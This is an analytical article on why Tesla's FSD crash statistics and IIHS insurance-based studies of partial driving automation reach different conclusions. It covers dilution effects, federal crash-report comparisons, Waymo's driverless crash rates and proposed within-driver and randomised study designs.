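Tesla's data show about half as many major collisions with FSD as with manual driving on the same mix of roads, while IIHS finds no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Both results can be accurate because Tesla and IIHS counted different crashes in different cars and compared different groups of drivers.

| Source | What counts as a crash | Exposure | Who is compared with whom | Likely bias |
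|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's FSD figures | A restraint deploys (major), or speed changes by at least 8 km/h (minor) | Miles with FSD on and off | FSD driving with manual driving, largely by different owners | Favours FSD, because drivers choose when to use it |
| Federal crash reports | Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user struck | None | Nobody, unless mileage comes from elsewhere | Makes carmakers with connected cars look worse |
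| Insurance claims and police records | A claim, or a crash that police recorded | Insured vehicle years or estimated miles | Cars that have the system with cars that lack it | Shrinks any effect towards zero, while differences between buyers can push it either way |

The definition of a crash can be enough to make a safety record look striking. Koopman cites a claim that Super Cruise had no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles, and notes that at-fault crashes are only some of all crashes. Manually driven Teslas would have about 150 major collisions over that distance on highways. With partial automation the human is still the driver, so a carmaker can blame nearly any crash on its customer or on another vehicle.

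### How a large effect can vanish from insurance claims

A system can only affect crashes that would happen while it is on, so its effect on a car's total is:

change in total crashes = share of crashes that would happen with the system on × change in those crashes

Some studies measure crashes only while the system is on, and others measure all crashes of cars equipped with it. If 10% of crashes would otherwise happen while the system is on, and the system halves those crashes, the first kind of study will correctly find a 50% reduction and the second a 5% reduction.

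HLDI's data can't reliably detect a change of 5%. When BMW's Driving Assistant Plus is compared with the package below it, which lacked lane centring, the 95% confidence interval for the change in claims is −10% to +6% for collision and −15% to +16% for property damage. For Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, the 2019 intervals were −9% to +7% for collision and −23% to +1% for property damage.

The true effect of these systems may be smaller than 5%, because owners use them so little. Leslie and colleagues found that Cadillac owners used Super Cruise for about 18% of their driving on compatible roads. Highways also have few crashes per mile. Tesla reports that its manually driven cars with crash avoidance features did 46% of their 2025 miles on highways but had 25% of their minor collisions there. The table assumes that the same 25% applies to insurance claims and that drivers use the system only on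 highways.

| Use of the system | Share of claims arising with it on | Total claims if it halves crashes | Total claims if it doubles crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% of highway driving | 4.5% | −2% | +4.5% |
| Half of highway driving | 12% | −6% | +12% |
| All highway driving | 25% | −12% | +25% |

All four intervals include falls of 2% and 6%. HLDI's collision results would rule out a halving only if owners used the system for at least roughly three-quarters of their highway driving. Its property damage results wouldn't rule out a halving even then. The real share of claims is probably lower than in the table, because many claims come from low-speed scrapes in places where nobody uses these systems.

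Dilution can hide harm just as easily. If a system doubled crashes while it was on, and owners used it for 18% of their highway driving, three of the four intervals would still include the resulting rise in claims.

HLDI has made the same argument about its own results. Matt Moore, an HLDI senior vice president quoted in Torque News, suggested that lane centring may have added no benefit because it is meant for freeways, "which are comparatively safer than other roads," and works only when the driver switches it on.

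HLDI also had few suitable comparison cars. Insurance-Canada.ca (2020) reports that in HLDI's first BMW study, Driving Assistant Plus, which includes lane centring, accounted for about 120,000 insured vehicle years, while the package without it accounted for only about 30,000. Adding more cars with lane centring would therefore have helped little. To distinguish a 5% fall in property damage claims from chance, HLDI would need about nine times as much data on both packages as it had in its 2021 update.

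The same problem limits what we can learn about FSD from insurance records. In Tesla's North American data for January to October 2025, Hardware 4 cars on FSD account for 7% of the miles. If FSD halved major collisions on those miles, the total for all these Teslas, including those driven manually, would have fallen by less than 3%. Koopman points to Tesla's "lackluster" insurance records for injury and medical claims. Those records can't show whether FSD improves safety, but they cast doubt on Tesla's estimate that its manually driven cars crash about a third as often as the average American vehicle.

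### What dilution cannot explain

Dilution makes an effect smaller, so it can't explain why Cicchino found a larger difference for ProPILOT Assist on slow roads than on highways. Even if ProPILOT prevented every rear-end crash while it was on, owners would have to use it for at least 43% of their risk-weighted driving on slow roads to produce the 43% reduction there. If the true reduction were at the low end of the confidence interval, they would still have to use it for at least 20%.

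The highway result also looks too large. Cicchino found 26% fewer highway rear-end crashes, but if Rogue owners used ProPILOT only as much as Cadillac owners used Super Cruise, even a perfect system would prevent only 18%. Rogue owners may have used their system more, and the true reduction could be much smaller than 26%. But an effect diluted by part-time use should have been hard to detect in these data, and Cicchino found large differences in every comparison. Differences between the cars and their owners more likely explain the result than the automation does.

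### How much the older systems reveal about FSD

Koopman writes that IIHS considers "features like FSD" to be conveniences, and that Tesla has shown nothing to suggest otherwise. But IIHS based that conclusion on data from BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017 and Nissans from 2017 to 2019. According to HLDI, BMW's system steered only when it could detect the lane lines or, below 40 mph, the vehicle in front. It couldn't turn at a junction or stop for a red light.

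Most of the benefit Tesla reports for FSD comes from roads where drivers rarely used these older systems. On FSD's mix of roads, manually driven Teslas would have had about 370 more major collisions than FSD had, and about 255 of those (69%) would have happened away from highways. The BMW and Nissan results provide almost no evidence about that part of the benefit. They also can't rule out new dangers in cities, such as running red lights, because those systems were designed for highways.

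The Nissan study is more useful as a warning about comparisons between owners. It found a 43% difference between cars of the same model on roads where the system was probably off most of the time. Tesla's reduction after adjusting for road type is 49%, and its comparison also involves different owners and, in part, different cars. Some of the 43% may come from differences in how much Rogue owners drove on slow roads. Tesla avoids this problem by measuring mileage on each class of road. Still, unmeasured differences between groups of drivers can clearly be large.

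### Tesla's count against the federal reports

Tesla reported 382 major collisions with FSD on Hardware 4 cars from January to October 2025 to the Dutch authority, RDW. Those in the United States that set off an airbag should also appear in the federal file. Outsiders can't match them one by one because Tesla redacts the software version, but they can check whether the totals are compatible.

Electrek counted 1,043 Tesla crashes in the federal file for 2025, 476 of them in the first half of the year. If the remaining 567 were spread evenly over the second half, about 850 happened from January through October. The federal count should be higher than Tesla's for most of the reasons below.

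| | Tesla's count for RDW | Federal file | Effect on the federal count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | North America | United States | Lower |
| System | FSD | FSD and Autopilot | Higher |
| Hardware | Hardware 4 | All | Higher |
| System on within | 5 seconds of the crash | 30 seconds of the crash | Higher |
| Severity | A restraint deployed in the Tesla | An airbag in any vehicle, or another trigger | Mostly higher |

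The federal total of 850 crash reports is large enough to include Tesla's 382 FSD crashes, but it limits how many more Tesla could have left out. FSD would lose its whole advantage over manual driving only if Tesla had omitted about 370 major collisions. Those would make up nearly 80% of the remaining 470 or so federal reports, leaving few for Autopilot, older cars and crashes without an airbag deployment. The actual remainder is somewhat larger because some of Tesla's 382 crashes happened outside the United States.

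Federal and Tesla counts can be compared more closely for airbag crashes. The federal counts below cover January to September 2025 and are inferred from Motorhead's growth percentages. Tesla's counts for the same months come from its quarterly data.

| January to September 2025 | Tesla's major collisions, FSD on Hardware 4 | Federal airbag crashes, all Tesla systems |
|---|---|---|
| Highways | 116 | about 206 |
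| Other roads | 206 | about 145 |
| Total | 322 | about 351 |

The federal crash count exceeds Tesla's by only 29, which is suspiciously few because the federal count should also include Autopilot and older cars. Away from highways, the federal count is lower than Tesla's, which should be impossible if both counts were complete and used the same definitions.

Different road labels could explain part of the mismatch. Tesla counts only limited-access roads as highways, while the federal category may include other major roads. But Tesla counted only 28 of these collisions on arterials, and reclassifying them all as highway collisions would still leave 178 on other roads. Other collisions may have happened in Canada or Mexico, or triggered only a seat-belt tensioner, which doesn't by itself make a crash reportable. Some federal reports could also be missing, or Motorhead could have left out reports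 with incomplete fields.

The total number of reports is compatible with Tesla's count, but the airbag reports don't fit it well. This doesn't suggest that Tesla hid FSD crashes from RDW, because its count would then be lower than the federal file implies. Manually driven Teslas would have had about 640 major collisions over the same miles and mix of roads, so even if all 351 federal airbag crashes had involved FSD on Hardware 4, FSD's rate would be 45% lower. Assuming a tenth of the FSD miles were outside the United States, it would be 39% lower. These limits depend on the federal airbag count being complete, which is doubtful.

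Even if the two sources agreed, that would be weak confirmation, because Tesla supplies the data for both. Both may miss crashes that destroy the car's transmitter, and NHTSA (2025) is auditing Tesla's late reports. NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* reports that carmakers collect data from these systems inconsistently because there are no federal requirements for recording it, which limits the value of the federal file.

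A better test would start with crashes recorded outside the federal data. Lambert describes a crash in Vineland, New Jersey, in which a Model Y crossed a median and killed another driver. Electrek noticed from news coverage that the crash was missing from the federal data, and it appeared in the next release. Researchers could make this comparison systematically, using police files and court records that confirm a system was on. If 40 of 50 such crashes were in the federal data, for example, the data would be about 80% complete for crashes of that kind.

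### What Waymo's mileage made possible

When a company shares its mileage, researchers can calculate a crash rate from the federal reports. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) did this for driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Cruise and Zoox, two other companies in the data, don't, so IIHS could count their crashes but not calculate their rates.

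The hardest step was making driverless vehicles' crashes comparable with those of human drivers. About half of all crashes are never reported to the police, whereas driverless-vehicle companies had to report even minor scrapes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that they judged a reasonable person would have reported.

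Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.3 per million. That was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places and years. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for that reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgement about which crashes were reportable matters more than chance, because counting twice as many Waymo crashes would have lowered the reduction to 36%. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

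These results don't apply to supervised systems. A driverless Waymo has to handle every hazard on its trip, while a car with partial automation can leave a hazard to a driver who may not be watching. A driver could also catch errors the software would miss, so supervision might make the same software safer or less safe. Waymo's record doesn't show which, and Teoh and colleagues restrict their findings to driverless operation.

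Selective engagement is also less of a problem for Waymo. An owner using FSD can take over when it starts to snow, which moves the dangerous miles into another category. Waymo chooses the areas it serves, but nobody in the car takes over when conditions get worse.

IIHS could not repeat this study for Tesla with mileage alone, because the method depends on written accounts that Tesla redacts. If Tesla shared its mileage for each system and disclosed which one was on in each crash, researchers could still calculate rates for airbag crashes without having to judge severity.

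### Comparing drivers with themselves

Cicchino concluded that studies that include data on actual system use would be key. Tesla already has such data, but it compares all FSD driving with all manual driving, so the result depends partly on who uses the system most. The example below uses two invented groups of owners who drive the same distance, and a system that has no effect on safety.

| | Crashes per million miles, either mode | Share of miles on the system |
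|---|---|---|
| Cautious owners | 1 | 80% |
| Other owners | 3 | 20% |

With the system on, the combined rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. With it off, the rate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. The system appears to cut the crash rate by 46%, although no owner crashes less often when using it.

A within-driver comparison avoids this by comparing each owner's crash rate with the system on to their rate with it off. Anything that stays the same, such as the car, the owner's general caution and the local roads, cancels out. Most owners have no crashes, so researchers would pool those who do and test whether more or fewer of their crashes happened with the system on than their mileage predicts. If owners split their miles evenly between driving with the system on and off, about 310 crashes would be enough to distinguish a one-fifth reduction from chance. Tesla recorded more crashes than that on FSD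 alone in ten months.

Owners would still choose the system for easier trips, but researchers could reduce this problem by comparing an owner's commute on FSD with the same commute driven manually, at the same time of day and in similar weather and traffic. Tesla can't yet do this across its fleet, but it already assigns miles to road classes and dates, so adding weather records for the same places and times seems feasible.

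Matched trips could also avoid the dispute over whether to use a five-second or 30-second cutoff after a takeover. Researchers could classify each whole trip by the mode in which it began, so a crash on a trip begun in FSD would count against FSD however long ago the driver had taken over. Frequent switching between modes would make FSD's effect harder to detect, but drivers could no longer improve its record by taking over in dangerous places.

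Another check would compare crashes that the system can't influence, much as Cicchino used slow roads. A car waiting at a red light, for example, can do little to avoid being hit from behind. If Teslas on FSD were hit this way 30% less often per stop than manually driven ones, FSD drivers would probably be using safer roads or driving at safer times. The check would only work with stationary cars, because the way a moving car brakes can affect whether it is hit. Smooth braking may partly explain why Waymo's driverless cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers overall.

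### Randomising access

Only random assignment would also account for differences that nobody has measured. A carmaker could randomly choose some of the owners who don't have the system, give them free access, and compare their crashes with those of the owners who weren't chosen. Researchers would have to count every crash in both groups, including crashes in manual driving, because owners would still decide when to switch the system on.

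Dilution affects this design too, but researchers can correct for it. Suppose owners with free access use the system for 40% of their miles, those miles are as risky as the rest, and the system halves crashes on the miles where it is used. The group's total crashes would then fall by 20%. Dividing 20% by 40% gives the 50% reduction from using the system, provided that access affects crashes only through use.

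At Tesla's rate for manual driving of about 0.5 major collisions per million miles, and 12,000 miles per car a year, a year-long trial would need about 58,000 cars in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that 20% fall. Counting minor collisions too would reduce the number to about 14,000. If owners used the system for only a tenth of their driving, the groups would need to be about 17 times larger. NHTSA's FSD investigation covers nearly 2.9 million cars, so even the larger trial might be possible.

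A carmaker could also randomise which owners get a software update a few months before the others. That would measure the update's effect on crashes directly, including any extra crashes that happen because drivers trust the improved system more and watch it less.
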